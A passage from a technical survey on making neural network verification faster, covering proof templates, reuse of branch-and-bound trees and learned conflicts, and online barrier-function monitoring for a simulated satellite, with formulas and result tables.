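The test in step 3 has to be quick, or it will use up the time it saves. Fischer and colleagues propagate zonotopes, which are sets of the form c + α1·v1 + ... + αm·vm, where each coefficient α ranges independently from −1 to 1. Zonotopes record some dependencies between neurons' values that intervals lose. But testing whether one general zonotope lies inside another is infeasible at this size, so the templates are boxes. To check whether a zonotope lies inside a box, the verifier adds up the absolute values of the v's for each neuron, which gives the zonotope's bounding box around c. It then compares the lower and upper bounds for each neuron, which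 takes 400 comparisons for a layer of 200 neurons.

Putting a box around a zonotope can make the proof fail. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 1 and 3, and the specification requires that they differ by at most 0.5. The zonotope satisfies this, but the box around it includes the point (3, 1), where they differ by 2. If the verifier shrinks the box around its centre to a quarter of its width, both values lie between 1.75 and 2.25, so they differ by at most 0.5 and the proof holds.

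The full procedure uses two binary searches. The first looks for the largest ε for which the verifier can prove the noise set around the image. The verifier then encloses the resulting zonotope at layer k in a box, and the second search looks for the largest factor, above or below 1, by which it can scale this box and still prove it. These searches may miss the true maximum, because this type of verifier sometimes fails on a set and succeeds on a larger one. This can only reduce the number of matches, since the verifier has proved whichever box it stores.

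### What a template costs and saves

If B is the time to build the templates and r the number of queries, the total time is

B + r · (P + M + (1 − ρ) · R),

where P is the time to propagate a query through the first k layers, M the time to compare it with the templates, and R the time for the remaining layers. The match rate ρ is the share of queries that fit inside a template.

Suppose that all L layers take equally long, and leave out B and M for now. A query then costs

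k/L + (1 − ρ) · (L − k)/L

of a full verification. For a network with 7 layers, a template at layer 2 and 85.6% matches, this is 2/7 + 0.144 · 5/7, or about 39%. The gain is therefore at most 2.6-fold before the template is paid for.

These numbers come from a test with 2 × 2 patches on MNIST. There are 729 possible positions for the patch, so each image gives 729 queries. The network has 7 layers of 200 neurons, and each row below uses a single template:

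| Template at layer | Match rate | Cost per query by the formula | Gain by the formula | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 84% | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 39% | 2.57 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 46% | 2.16 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 59% | 1.69 | 1.49 |

A later template matches more queries but leaves fewer layers to skip. Layer 2 is the best compromise here.

The time spent building the template explains part of the gap between the last two columns. Fischer and colleagues also calculated the gains if every query matched, with and without this time. The difference implies that a template takes about 0.06 s to build, about as long as 20 ordinary verifications. At layer 2, each query saves about 1.4 ms on average, so it takes roughly 40 queries to make up the build time.

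Das and colleagues rearrange the same formula to find the lowest match rate at which a template is worth building. With the figures above, that rate is about 7% for 729 queries, 32% for 100, and 97% for 30.

### Patches and rotations

The main experiments used 100 images from each data set. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and a 2 × 2 patch has 961 possible positions in each one. The patch tests use a template at both layer 2 and layer 3. All times are per image.

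| Test | Queries | Match rate | Without templates | With templates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST patches, 7 layers of 200 | 729 | 94.1% | 2.10 s | 1.10 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST patches, 9 layers of 500 | 729 | 93.0% | 2.70 s | 1.32 s | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 patches, 7 layers of 200 | 961 | 33.7% | 3.28 s | 2.45 s | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 patches, 9 layers of 500 | 961 | 34.2% | 5.48 s | 4.48 s | 1.2 |
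| MNIST, small rotations, coarse split | 64 | 73.1% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s | 1.6 |
| MNIST, small rotations, fine split | 1,000 | 94.9% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s | 2.9 |
| MNIST, rotations up to 40° | 200 | 38.0% | 11.79 s | 9.15 s | 1.3 |

The small rotations go up to 2° in either direction and are combined with slight changes in contrast and brightness. The verifier splits this range into pieces and treats each piece as a query. Finer pieces give smaller sets, which fit into the template more often, and they spread the work of creating the template over more queries.

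The low match rates on CIFAR-10 are partly due to the verifier, which could prove only 42.2% of the patch queries on the smaller network. The templates matched about four-fifths as many. When the verifier can't prove a query, it usually has to analyze every layer and also do the template comparison, so templates mainly speed up the proofs that succeed.

The formula also doesn't fit CIFAR-10 well. With a single template at layer 3, it predicts a gain of at most 1.24, but the measured gain was 1.41. The later layers probably took longer than the early ones, since a zonotope gets an extra term for each neuron that could be active or inactive.

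Using more templates doesn't always speed up verification. In the MNIST patch test, four templates matched 95.0% of the queries instead of 94.1%, but verification took 3.49 s, longer than with no templates. But for rotations up to 40°, three templates at different angles matched 58.5% of the queries and cut the time to 8.34 s.

Das and colleagues trace much of the variation in match rates to neurons whose interval crosses zero, which they call unstable. If a neuron is unstable in a query, it must also be unstable in any template that contains the query. When queries have different unstable neurons, all of those neurons are unstable in a template that covers every query, and its bounds are then likely to be too loose to prove anything. Networks trained with verification in mind generally had higher match rates than ordinarily trained networks.

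The choice of layer can matter as much as the network. Das and colleagues had used fixed templates at layers 2 and 3 for the digit network on which only 0.5% of queries matched. Their tool FastCert instead tests templates on 200 sample queries and keeps only the layers where enough queries match to save time. On the same network, it matched 88.7% of queries, and verification ran 1.17 times as fast as without templates, up from 0.91 times. Where no layer matched enough queries, FastCert switched templates off, which reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%.

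### Why convolutional networks match late

All the networks in the 2022 experiments are fully connected, so every neuron receives all the values from the previous layer. In a convolutional network, a neuron in an early layer receives only a small neighbourhood of pixels.

In the 100-pixel example, suppose each neuron adds up a block of 3 × 3 pixels. Noise of 0.05 per pixel can now shift the sum by only 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, while a patch inside the block can still shift it by 2, so the patch set no longer fits inside the noise set. The neuron would have to add up at least 40 pixels for noise to shift the sum as much as the patch does. With 3 × 3 filters, the area that influences a neuron grows to 5 × 5 pixels in the second layer and 7 × 7 in the third, so a match is unlikely before the third layer. It may occur only in a much later layer, because pixels near the middle of the area usually affect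 the neuron more.

Fischer and colleagues expect matches only once the network pools information from larger regions, when few layers are left to skip. Later measurements support this. On convolutional networks, FastCert matched between 68% and 92% of queries, but the speedup was never more than 8%. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) had more success with a different task, adapting templates from one network to slightly altered versions of it, including convolutional ones. They report a median speedup of 1.55x for networks with rounded weights.

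### From still images to a stream

These timed tests used each set of templates for many disturbances of one still image. Fischer and colleagues also observed that proofs can be shared between different images, which is closer to the case of consecutive frames. They suggest designing templates for a distribution of inputs, but report no match rates or times for this in their main experiments. Das and colleagues also leave this question open.

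Whether a template saves time over a stream depends first on the number of queries per frame. If the specification is that no patch anywhere may change the class, each frame requires 729 queries. The verifier can then build a new template for each frame and still save time, even if consecutive frames have nothing in common. On the smaller MNIST network this takes 1.10 s per frame, or 11 periods of 0.1 s.

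If the template takes as long to create and saves as much time per match as in the patch test, then with one query per frame it needs about 40 frames, or 4 s at ten frames per second, to make up for the time spent creating it. During that time, the required class must stay the same and most frames must match at an early layer.

The 40° rotation test gives a rough idea of how many consecutive frames a template might cover. The test divides 80° of rotation into 200 pieces of 0.4° each, and the single template, built for the upright image, matched 38% of them. If the matches are the pieces closest to upright, the template covers about 15° in each direction. An image that started upright and turned 0.4° per frame would leave that range after about 38 frames. A digit turning on a plain background is a much easier case than a street seen from a moving car.

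Real video changes more slowly at deeper layers. In *Clockwork Convnets for Video Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Rakelly and colleagues (2016) measured how many labels differ between adjacent frames in a network that assigns a class to every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.26 for the pixels, 0.11 at layers 9 and 13, and 0.02 at layer 19. The difference was much larger in a video with a lot of motion.

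This is encouraging but weak evidence for templates, because a label can stay the same while the values behind it leave the template's intervals, and a single neuron outside its interval prevents a match. The most stable layer, layer 13, also saves the least work. If all 19 layers take equally long, a template there saves at most 6/19 of the work (32%), even if every frame matches.

In the patch test, one query took about 2.9 ms without any template, because the network is small and the verifier never splits. That fits easily into a period of 0.1 s, so speed was not really the obstacle. Verification needs to be faster for larger networks and for verifiers that split, but a speedup of two or three times wouldn't be enough there. As long as the same verifier builds the templates and checks the queries, a template at layer k of L can't give a speedup of more than L/k, which is 3.5 for layer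 2 of 7.

That limit disappears if a slower and more precise verifier proves the template. The soundness argument requires only a proof of T, by any method. A verifier could spend minutes splitting branches to prove a template in advance, and each matching frame would then need only a quick pass through the first k layers and a comparison of boxes. Fischer and colleagues note that a more precise verifier for the templates could prove queries that the fast one can't, but they left this for future work.

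## Reusing search trees and learned conflicts (2023 to 2026)

Fischer and colleagues' templates speed up a verifier that never splits. A complete verifier searches by splitting, and a later query may be able to reuse the resulting search tree and conflicts.

The tree records which neurons the verifier split and in what order. Its inner nodes are problems the verifier failed to settle, and its leaves are the problems where it stopped splitting. If the verifier proved a leaf safe, no input that produces the neuron states fixed at that leaf violates the specification. Elsaleh and colleagues call this combination of states a conflict.

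In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), the input set is [−7, 3] and the output must not exceed 12. The verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, x lies in [0, 3] and the output is at most 3, so "first neuron inactive" is a conflict. If it is active, x lies in [−7, 0], and the verifier finds the violation f(−7) = 14. The conflict means that no violation occurs while the first neuron is inactive. The neuron can still be inactive, as it is at x = 2.

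### Restarting from the leaves

A verifier can start a new query at the leaves of an old search tree instead of at the root. This is sound because each split separates inputs by whether a neuron receives a negative value, so every input in the new set belongs to exactly one child at each split and ends up in exactly one leaf. If the verifier proves the specification on every leaf, the specification holds for the whole set.

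The argument holds even if the tree came from a query with a different input set, output limits or weights, as long as the network has the same neurons. The verifier checks every leaf again with newly computed bounds, so no margin is necessary. If a leaf fails, the verifier splits it further, so the verifier also remains complete. Wei and Liu's stored cuts, which divide the input range instead of the neuron states, work for the same reason.

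The saved leaves have to cover the whole search space. The pseudocode in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, if implemented literally, doesn't ensure this. When time runs out, it saves the branches that are still waiting but not the branch it has just failed to prove, so a later query that started from the saved leaves would never examine that branch. The actual program avoids the problem because it doesn't restart from the leaves of a search that timed out.

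As with stored cuts, restarting skips only the failed attempts, which make up about half the work if every node takes equally long. Saving more requires a smaller tree.

### Pruning the tree for an updated network

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* describes IVAN, a tool that reuses a search tree after engineers change a network's weights, for example by rounding them to 8 or 16 bits. IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the first verification.

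Suppose the specification has the form c · y ≥ 0, so that a proof needs a lower bound of at least 0 on c · y. IVAN scores each split by how much it raised this bound on the side where it helped less. If the bound was −7 before the split, and −6 and −1 on the two sides after it, the score is 1. For each neuron, IVAN averages the scores over all the nodes where the verifier split it. When it has to choose new splits, it ranks the neurons by

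α · (the verifier's usual estimate) + (1 − α) · (average score − θ),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, and θ is the score that separates useful splits from useless ones.

IVAN then prunes the tree. If a split scored θ or less, IVAN deletes it, attaches the subtree on the side whose bound changed less directly to the parent, and discards the other subtree. The leaves still cover every input because each remaining split keeps both of its sides, even though the verifier made the splits in the kept subtree with the deleted neuron fixed in one state. Without that restriction, the leaves are larger problems than before and their old verdicts no longer apply, so IVAN checks them all again.

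In the tool's worked example, the tree has nine nodes, five of which are leaves. Verifying the updated network takes nine bound computations when starting from scratch, five when starting from the old leaves, and three when starting from the leaves of the pruned tree.

IVAN was tested on the local robustness of five networks. The table gives the speedup over verification from scratch, first for rounded weights and then for a stress test that randomly changed every weight by 10%.

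| Network | 16 bits, old leaves only | 16 bits, full IVAN | 8 bits, old leaves only | 8 bits, full IVAN | Random 10%, full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

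The geometric mean speedup was 2.4 on these image classifiers and 3.8 on the ACAS Xu networks. Reusing only the old leaves gave a speedup below 2 in all cases but one, where it was 2.51. A speedup above 2 is possible because nodes near the root have more undecided neurons and may take longer than leaves. After random changes of 10%, four of the five networks took longer with IVAN than without it, because the verifier then reuses splits from the old tree that no longer help.

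Speedups varied widely between problems. On the fully connected network with 16-bit weights, one proof fell from 75.54 s to 1.73 s, a factor of 43, because pruning cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28. For 83 other problems on the same network, the speedup was below 1.2, but these were easy and took only 16.27 s altogether. Speeding up the slow proofs most is useful for an offline verifier that works through a list, and also for a system with deadlines, where the slowest proofs are the ones likely to be late. However, a proof of 1.73 s would still be too slow for a system with a period of 0.1 s.

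If only the last layer changes, IVAN's developers can say in advance when the old tree will still be enough. Let m be the smallest lower bound on c · y over all the leaves, and let η be the greatest Euclidean length of the values that enter the last layer. If the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is δ, then c · y changes by at most ‖c‖ · δ · η. The old tree therefore still proves the specification if

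δ ≤ m / (‖c‖ · η).

With m = 2, ‖c‖ = 1.41 and η = 10, δ can be up to 0.14. Within this margin for weights, a verifier could even skip rechecking the leaves.

The developers also tried the built-in restart of Gurobi, a commercial solver, and saw no significant speedup. So the large gain that Bosman and colleagues got with the much simpler SYMPHONY may not extend to stronger solvers.

### Reusing leaves when the input set changes

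IVAN handles changes to the network while the input set stays fixed. For online verification, the opposite case is usually more important: the network stays fixed and the input set changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* comes close to this case. Each time its tool, FaVeX, changes which pixels of an image may vary, it restarts from the leaves of an earlier search tree, without pruning.

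On networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, leaf reuse cut the average time per explanation from 476.55 s to 275.47 s for traffic signs and from 197.55 s to 110.91 s for small photographs. These speedups, 1.73 and 1.78 times, are close to what would be expected from skipping the failed attempts. On convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons, the times rose or fell by less than 2%. According to the FaVeX paper, this is because there are many more neurons to choose from when splitting, so a split that helped in one query is unlikely to help in the next.

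Reusing a tree with too many leaves can slow verification, because the verifier has to check every old leaf even if the new query would have needed only a few. On the smaller convolutional network and handwritten digits, the full tool took 612.75 s when it discarded any tree with more than 25 leaves, and 785.96 s when it kept every tree.

FaVeX gained more from reusing its failed searches for counterexamples. Before attempting a proof, it looks for an input that changes the classification, starting from the input that came closest in the previous query and varying only the newly freed pixels. This reduced the time for traffic signs from 275.47 s to 55.40 s. Running the network on a candidate shows whether it is a real counterexample, so no separate proof is needed. An online verifier could do the same with consecutive inputs, but this would speed up only the steps where the specification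 is false.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the old tree to decide where to look for a violation first. Its tool, Olive, ranks the nodes by their depth and by the bounds the verifier computed for the original network. A very negative bound deep in the tree is more likely to indicate a real violation, because fewer neurons remain undecided and the bounds are tighter. In one of the paper's examples, IVAN checks three branches before it reaches the counterexample, while Olive goes directly to it.

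An old tree can also mislead the search if the new network behaves differently. Olive therefore has a second, balanced variant that sometimes tries less promising branches. In an example where the old tree points to the wrong branch, this variant needs four bound computations, compared with six for the greedy variant.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks. It was clearly faster than IVAN where a counterexample existed and about as fast where the specification held, as expected, since a proof has to cover every leaf whatever the order. A running system would mainly benefit by detecting violations earlier, which leaves more time for the fallback. Some of Olive's advantage probably has little to do with reuse. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) applies a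 similar ranking within a single query, with no old tree, and reports speedups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10.

### When a conflict stays valid

A verifier that reuses a conflict skips the branch without checking it again, so it needs a guarantee that the conflict still holds.

Let B be the set of forbidden outputs, meaning everything outside the allowed set Y. A query asks whether some input in X has an output in B. A set of neuron states is a conflict for this query if no input in X that produces those states has an output in B. Elsaleh and colleagues call a second query, with sets X2 and B2, a refinement of a first query, with sets X1 and B1, if both concern the same network and

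X2 ⊆ X1 and B2 ⊆ B1.

If the new input set lies inside the old one and the new query does not forbid any output that the old one allowed, then every conflict of the old query is provably also a conflict of the new one.

For the proof, suppose that some conflict of the first query is not a conflict of the second. Then some input x in X2 produces the listed neuron states and an output in B2. The network is the same in both queries, so x produces the same states and output in the first. Since X2 lies inside X1 and B2 lies inside B1, x is also in X1 and its output is in B1. This is a contradiction, because the conflict rules out any input in X1 that produces the listed states and a forbidden output.

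In the running example, the verifier learned from [−7, 3] that no violation occurs while the first neuron is inactive. This conflict still holds on [−6, 3], which lies inside [−7, 3]. Interval bounds on all of [−6, 3] give [0, 15], which does not prove the property. The conflict leaves only the inputs where the first neuron is active, and a second pass, over [−6, 0], gives [0, 12]. The verifier finishes after two passes instead of three.

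If the new query is not a refinement, reusing a conflict can make the verifier miss a violation. On [−5, 3] the output never exceeds 10, so "first neuron active" is a conflict. A verifier that reused this conflict on [−6.5, 3] would skip the branch containing the violation f(−6.5) = 13. The table compares the two kinds of reuse.

| Change since the old query | Old tree, all leaves checked again | Old conflicts |
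|---|---|---|
| Input set shrinks | sound | sound |
| Input set grows or moves | sound | can be unsound |
| Output limits loosen | sound | sound |
| Output limits tighten | sound | can be unsound |
| Weights change | sound | can be unsound |

Conflicts are useful only if the old query did not end in a proof, because a proof already shows that the specification holds on every subset of the old input set. In all three of Elsaleh and colleagues' applications, the later queries reuse conflicts from searches that found a counterexample or ran out of time.

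### What conflicts save

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflicts to Marabou, an established verifier. They pass the conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be true at once. Whenever the ordinary bounds fail to settle a branch, the SAT solver compares the neuron states fixed so far with the stored conflicts. If the branch contains every state in a conflict, Marabou drops the branch. If it contains all but one, Marabou fixes the remaining neuron to the opposite of its state in the conflict, without a split. For example, if neurons 1, 2 and 3 can't all be active in a violation, and the branch has fixed 1 and 2 as active, then 3 must be inactive.

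| Task | Time without conflicts | Time with conflicts | Solved without | Solved with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, 1,000 digit images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 |
| Spacecraft certificates, 491 queries | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 |

To find the robustness radius, Marabou searches for the largest ε at which the classification stays the same, to within 0.001. The search both raises and lowers ε, so each query inherits conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger ε. Reusing conflicts gave a speedup of 1.35. Even with inherited conflicts, Marabou could not solve more than four-fifths of the images within the time limit, although the network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

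The spacecraft queries come from training a neural certificate for a docking manoeuvre. Marabou first tries each query for 5 s. If it runs out of time, it halves the widest input range and passes the conflicts on to both halves, which are refinements of the original query by construction. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 queries that needed no such splitting. On the other 491, the speedup was 1.92. Timeouts explain little of the speedup, because the limit was 1,200 s and the two queries that only the new method solved can account for at most about 5 s of the 40 s difference in the averages.

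The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could inherit. For these images, reusing conflicts reduced the average set from 848.52 to 844.21 pixels, about 0.5%. Reuse slowed the search slightly during the first 20 s, while Marabou was still collecting conflicts, and helped after that.

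Few of the stored conflicts had an effect. In the radius task, Marabou recorded an average of 107.4 conflicts per image, and they closed a branch or fixed a neuron only 8.2 times. In the traffic sign task, the figures were 92.1 and 2.3. One likely reason is that Marabou stores every split on the path to a closed branch, including those that made no difference. If a conflict lists 20 neuron states, a later search must reach 19 of them before the conflict has any effect. Shorter conflicts would apply more often, but finding them takes extra computation, and Elsaleh and colleagues left this for future work.

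### Conflicts in a stream of inputs

Elsaleh and colleagues did not test a stream of inputs, but their theorem applies to one. If X(t) contains every image within ε of the current frame, the set for a new frame generally doesn't lie inside the old one. The new query then doesn't refine the old one, so the conflicts don't carry over.

The old conflicts do hold on the overlap of the two boxes, because the overlap lies inside the old set. For a controller with five inputs, if each range moves by a tenth of its width, the overlap makes up 0.9^5, or 59%, of the new box. The verifier could use the old conflicts there, but it would have to split the rest of the new box into up to five boxes and verify those without the conflicts. For an image with 3,072 inputs and the same shift, the overlap would be less than 10^−140 of the new box, too small for the old conflicts to be useful.

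A larger set E that contains several upcoming input sets would work better. Each later query is then a refinement of the query about E, as long as the network stays the same and the later queries don't forbid any additional outputs. The input sets don't have to contain one another.

If the verifier can prove E safe, all the later steps are safe too because E contains their input sets, as with Wei and Liu's enlarged sets. The proof may fail because E contains a violation that none of the coming input sets contains, or because the verifier runs out of time. Conflicts would then still let the later queries skip every branch that the verifier closed while working on E.

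A program would have to keep the conflicts from E apart from those it learns at individual steps. Suppose E is [−7, 3] in the running example, which gives the conflict "first neuron inactive". At step 1 the input set is [−5, 3], and the verifier adds the conflict "first neuron active". At step 2 the input set is [−6.5, 3], which lies inside E but not inside [−5, 3], so only the conflict from E is valid. If the program uses both, they rule out every state of the first neuron, and it reports a proof even though f(−6.5) = 13. Elsaleh and colleagues' program already stores conflicts under the query that produced them, so it could make this distinction.

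How much time this would save is unknown. A larger E lasts for more steps, but its bounds are looser, so the verifier closes fewer branches and must fix more neurons to close each one. The conflicts it learns are therefore longer and apply less often. The closest existing test is the search for the robustness radius, where each smaller set lies inside a larger one and reuse gave a speedup of 1.35 times. A stream might well gain less, because a query in the radius search can reuse conflicts from several larger radii, some only slightly larger, while every step in a stream would depend on the same E.

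## Verifying ahead of a moving system (2025)

Earlier proofs and conflicts are easiest to reuse when the set already checked contains the coming inputs, so it helps to predict those inputs. In a physical system, the laws of motion limit what they can be. A satellite with weak thrusters can't move far from its expected path in a second, whatever its controller does. Henzinger and colleagues use such limits to bound every state the system could soon reach, and they verify only that region while the system runs. If a check fails, a backup controller can take over before the system reaches the region.

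### Barrier functions

The network they verify is a barrier function rather than the controller itself. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state x of the system, such as its position and velocity. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state where the system can start.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Where B(x) = 0, the system's motion never makes B decrease.

A system that meets all three starts among the states with B(x) ≥ 0 and can't leave them, so it never becomes unsafe. The general definition also limits how fast B may fall before it reaches 0. Engineers often train B as a network together with the controller, but they still have to verify it afterward.

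For example, a vehicle moves along a line, and its controller chooses a velocity u between −1 and 1 m/s. Positions more than 5 m from the origin are unsafe, and the barrier function is

B(x) = 4 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 4 minus the distance from the origin. At x = 4, B falls at the rate u, so the third condition requires u ≤ 0 there. At x = −4 it requires u ≥ 0.

Henzinger and colleagues use a grid to illustrate how much computation it takes to check such conditions everywhere. Suppose the states fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, L is a Lipschitz constant and c is the required precision. The grid points can then be c/L apart, so covering the whole cube takes about (L/c)^d points, while covering a path of length 1 takes about L/c. With L/c = 100 and six dimensions, that is 10^12 points for the cube and 100 for the path.

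The figure of 100 is too low, because nobody knows the exact path in advance. The monitor, the program that runs these checks, has to cover a region around the path, and this region also has d dimensions. With six dimensions, a region a tenth as wide as the cube in each direction takes a million points. That is a millionth of the full grid, but the monitor needs a new region at every step.

### When each check has to finish

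Suppose the monitor observes the state every ε seconds, and the fallback needs h seconds of warning, for example to stop a vehicle. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if each check covers the next 2ε + h seconds and finishes within ε seconds, then the certificate holds for at least the next h seconds whenever the monitor's latest verdict is positive.

One ε allows for the time the check takes, and the other for the time until the next verdict replaces it. With ε = 0.1 s and h = 2 s, each check has to cover 2.2 s:

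| Time | Event | Guarantee lasts until | Warning time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | check A starts | – | – |
| 0.1 s | A finishes, check B starts | 2.2 s | 2.1 s |
| just before 0.2 s | A's verdict is still the latest | 2.2 s | 2.0 s |
| 0.2 s | B finishes | 2.3 s | 2.1 s |

If A covered only ε + h = 2.1 s, the warning time would drop to 1.9 s just before B finished, and the vehicle might not be able to stop. The first verdict arrives at 0.1 s, so the proof assumes that someone had already verified the first ε + h seconds of operation when the system started.

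Henzinger and colleagues suggest starting each new check on its own thread if a check takes longer than ε. By the same reasoning, a check that takes T seconds must cover T + ε + h seconds, and the monitor needs T/ε threads, rounded up. With T = 0.5 s, each check must cover 2.6 s, and the monitor needs five threads. But a longer lookahead makes the region larger and the check slower, so extra threads can't compensate for an arbitrarily slow verifier. The same limit applies when Wei and Liu prove enlarged sets in the background.

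### Searching for the boundary

The theorem works with any sound way of bounding the system's future states and any verifier for the resulting region. For ReLU barrier functions, Henzinger and colleagues use the following procedure at each time step:

1. Start from the current state and add all states that the system could reach in one more step, given the limits on its control inputs. Repeat this up to the horizon. The growing region is called a cone.
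2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, accept and wait for the next observation.
3. Otherwise pick an unsafe state in the cone. B is at least 0 at the current state and negative at the unsafe one, so a binary search along the line between them finds a point where B = 0.
4. Determine which neurons are active at that point. B is linear on the region of states with this pattern, so linear inequalities are enough to check the barrier conditions there.
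5. Move on to the neighbouring regions, whose patterns differ in exactly one neuron, and check those that meet the cone. Regions outside the cone wait until it has grown.
6. If any region fails, trigger the fallback.

For the vehicle at x = 1 with an unsafe state at x = 7, the binary search finds the boundary at x = 4 immediately. In the region around it, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive.

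The search from neighbour to neighbour comes from *SEEV*, a tool by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) that verifies the whole boundary before deployment. They assume the boundary is connected, and if it isn't, they repeat the search for each piece. The online version starts from a single unsafe state, so it could miss a separate piece. If the vehicle is at x = 0 and the monitor looks 6 s ahead, the cone contains both boundary points, 4 and −4. Their patterns differ in two neurons, and no boundary region lies between them. A search that follows only the boundary from x = 4 would therefore never check x = −4, and would miss an error in the controller there.

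The monitor also has access only to limits on the controller's outputs, although the third condition depends on the actual outputs. At x = 4, the limits allow some velocities that keep the vehicle inside and others that take it out. This barrier function would therefore fail a test that requires the condition to hold for every allowed velocity, but pass one that requires it to hold for at least one, even though a controller that always output u = 1 would still drive the vehicle out. The pseudocode does not specify which test applies. SEEV uses the weaker test, but adds a filter that replaces the controller's output with the nearest one that satisfies the conditions.

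### What a positive verdict guarantees

The procedure skips the verifier when the cone contains no unsafe state, and the theorem doesn't account for this. Suppose the vehicle is at x = 4, its controller wrongly chooses u = 1, and the monitor looks 0.5 s ahead. The cone [3.5, 4.5] has no unsafe states, so the verdict is positive even though the barrier condition fails at x = 4.

A positive verdict still means that the vehicle is safe for the next 0.5 s, because the cone contains every position it can reach. For many systems, this is the guarantee that matters. But the vehicle can now leave the certified set undetected. At x = 4.6 the cone reaches 5.1, and the binary search finds no boundary because B is negative at both ends. The program has to treat this as a failed check, which it can do by evaluating B at the current state. With the theorem's timing, the warning still comes at least h seconds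 before the vehicle could become unsafe, since the previous cone contained no unsafe state.

Henzinger and colleagues mark verified regions so that a search doesn't check them twice, but they don't say whether they keep the marks for the next time step. Keeping them would be sound if each check covered a whole region and the barrier function, the dynamics and the input limits stayed the same. The verdict on a region then wouldn't depend on where the system is, so it would need no margin and would stay valid at later time steps. If the verifier checks only the part of a region inside the cone, it can reuse the verdict only for that part.

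Reuse could save a lot of time, because two cones that extend 20 s ahead from states 0.1 s apart usually share most of their regions. Storing the regions would take little memory. Zhang and colleagues found 4,918 boundary regions for a spacecraft network with 32 neurons, which would fit in about 20 kB at one bit per neuron. The first search in a new area would still take as long as before, so reuse would lower the average time more than the worst case.

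### The satellite test

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 s. They used SEEV to verify the same barrier networks before deployment. They monitored 323 runs per network, each from a random starting state. For the two larger networks, the times in brackets are for runs in which a check failed.

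| Barrier network | Verification before deployment | Average check, 40 steps ahead | Average check, 200 steps ahead | Runs with a failed check, 40 / 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | proved in 50 s | 2.52 ms | 4.06 ms | 0 / 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | proved in 253 s | 2.72 ms | 8.21 ms | 0 / 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no result after 2 hours | 2.76 ms (6.18 ms) | 4.01 ms (7.84 ms) | 5 / 164 |
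| 16 layers of 16 | violation found in 6 s | 3.09 ms (6.49 ms) | 4.39 ms (8.93 ms) | 5 / 181 |

(The published counts for the 8-layer network add up to only 306 runs at 200 steps. The numbers of successful runs are the same as for the 16-layer network, which suggests a copying error.)

The average time stayed below 16 ms per step in all tests, less than a sixth of the 0.1 s control interval. This is the first method in this line of work whose average times fit comfortably within 0.1 s. However, the networks are tiny, with 16 to 256 neurons, and the satellite's equations of motion are linear.

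The theorem also requires every check to finish in time, but Henzinger and colleagues report only averages. Slow checks are most likely near the boundary, where the cone meets many regions and a late verdict does the most harm.

For the two small networks, verification before deployment is the better choice if the satellite runs for long. At 4.06 ms per step, the monitor uses 50 s of computation in about 21 minutes of operation, and for the 4-layer network it uses 253 s in about 51 minutes. The proof before deployment also covers every state, not just the next 20 s. Online checks are more useful for the 8-layer network, where SEEV returned no result. That advantage may shrink as static tools improve. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces slower logic-based solvers with linear bounds to verify larger barrier networks. SEEV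 can also train a network to have fewer boundary regions. For a spacecraft network with four layers of 8, this reduced the number of regions from over 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the certified set, which would probably speed up online checks too.

Checking a longer horizon finds more violations but also causes more interventions. With the 16-layer network, the share of runs with a failed check rose from 2% at a horizon of 40 steps to 56% at 200. Some of these violations may lie in parts of the cone that the satellite would never have entered. Extending the horizon far beyond what the fallback needs therefore takes control away from the normal controller for little benefit.

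### When a check fails or comes late

After a failed check, the monitor issues a warning and can hand control to a backup controller. Its verdict then stays negative for the rest of the run. A late check should count as a failed one. In the timeline above, if B has no result by 0.2 s, exactly 2 s of A's guarantee remain, so the backup controller has to take over then.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback can still come too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified set. A car travelling at its top speed of 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. With 1.5 s of warning, an obstacle may be only 30 m away, too close for braking to prevent a collision. At least 2 s of warning would give the car enough room to stop.

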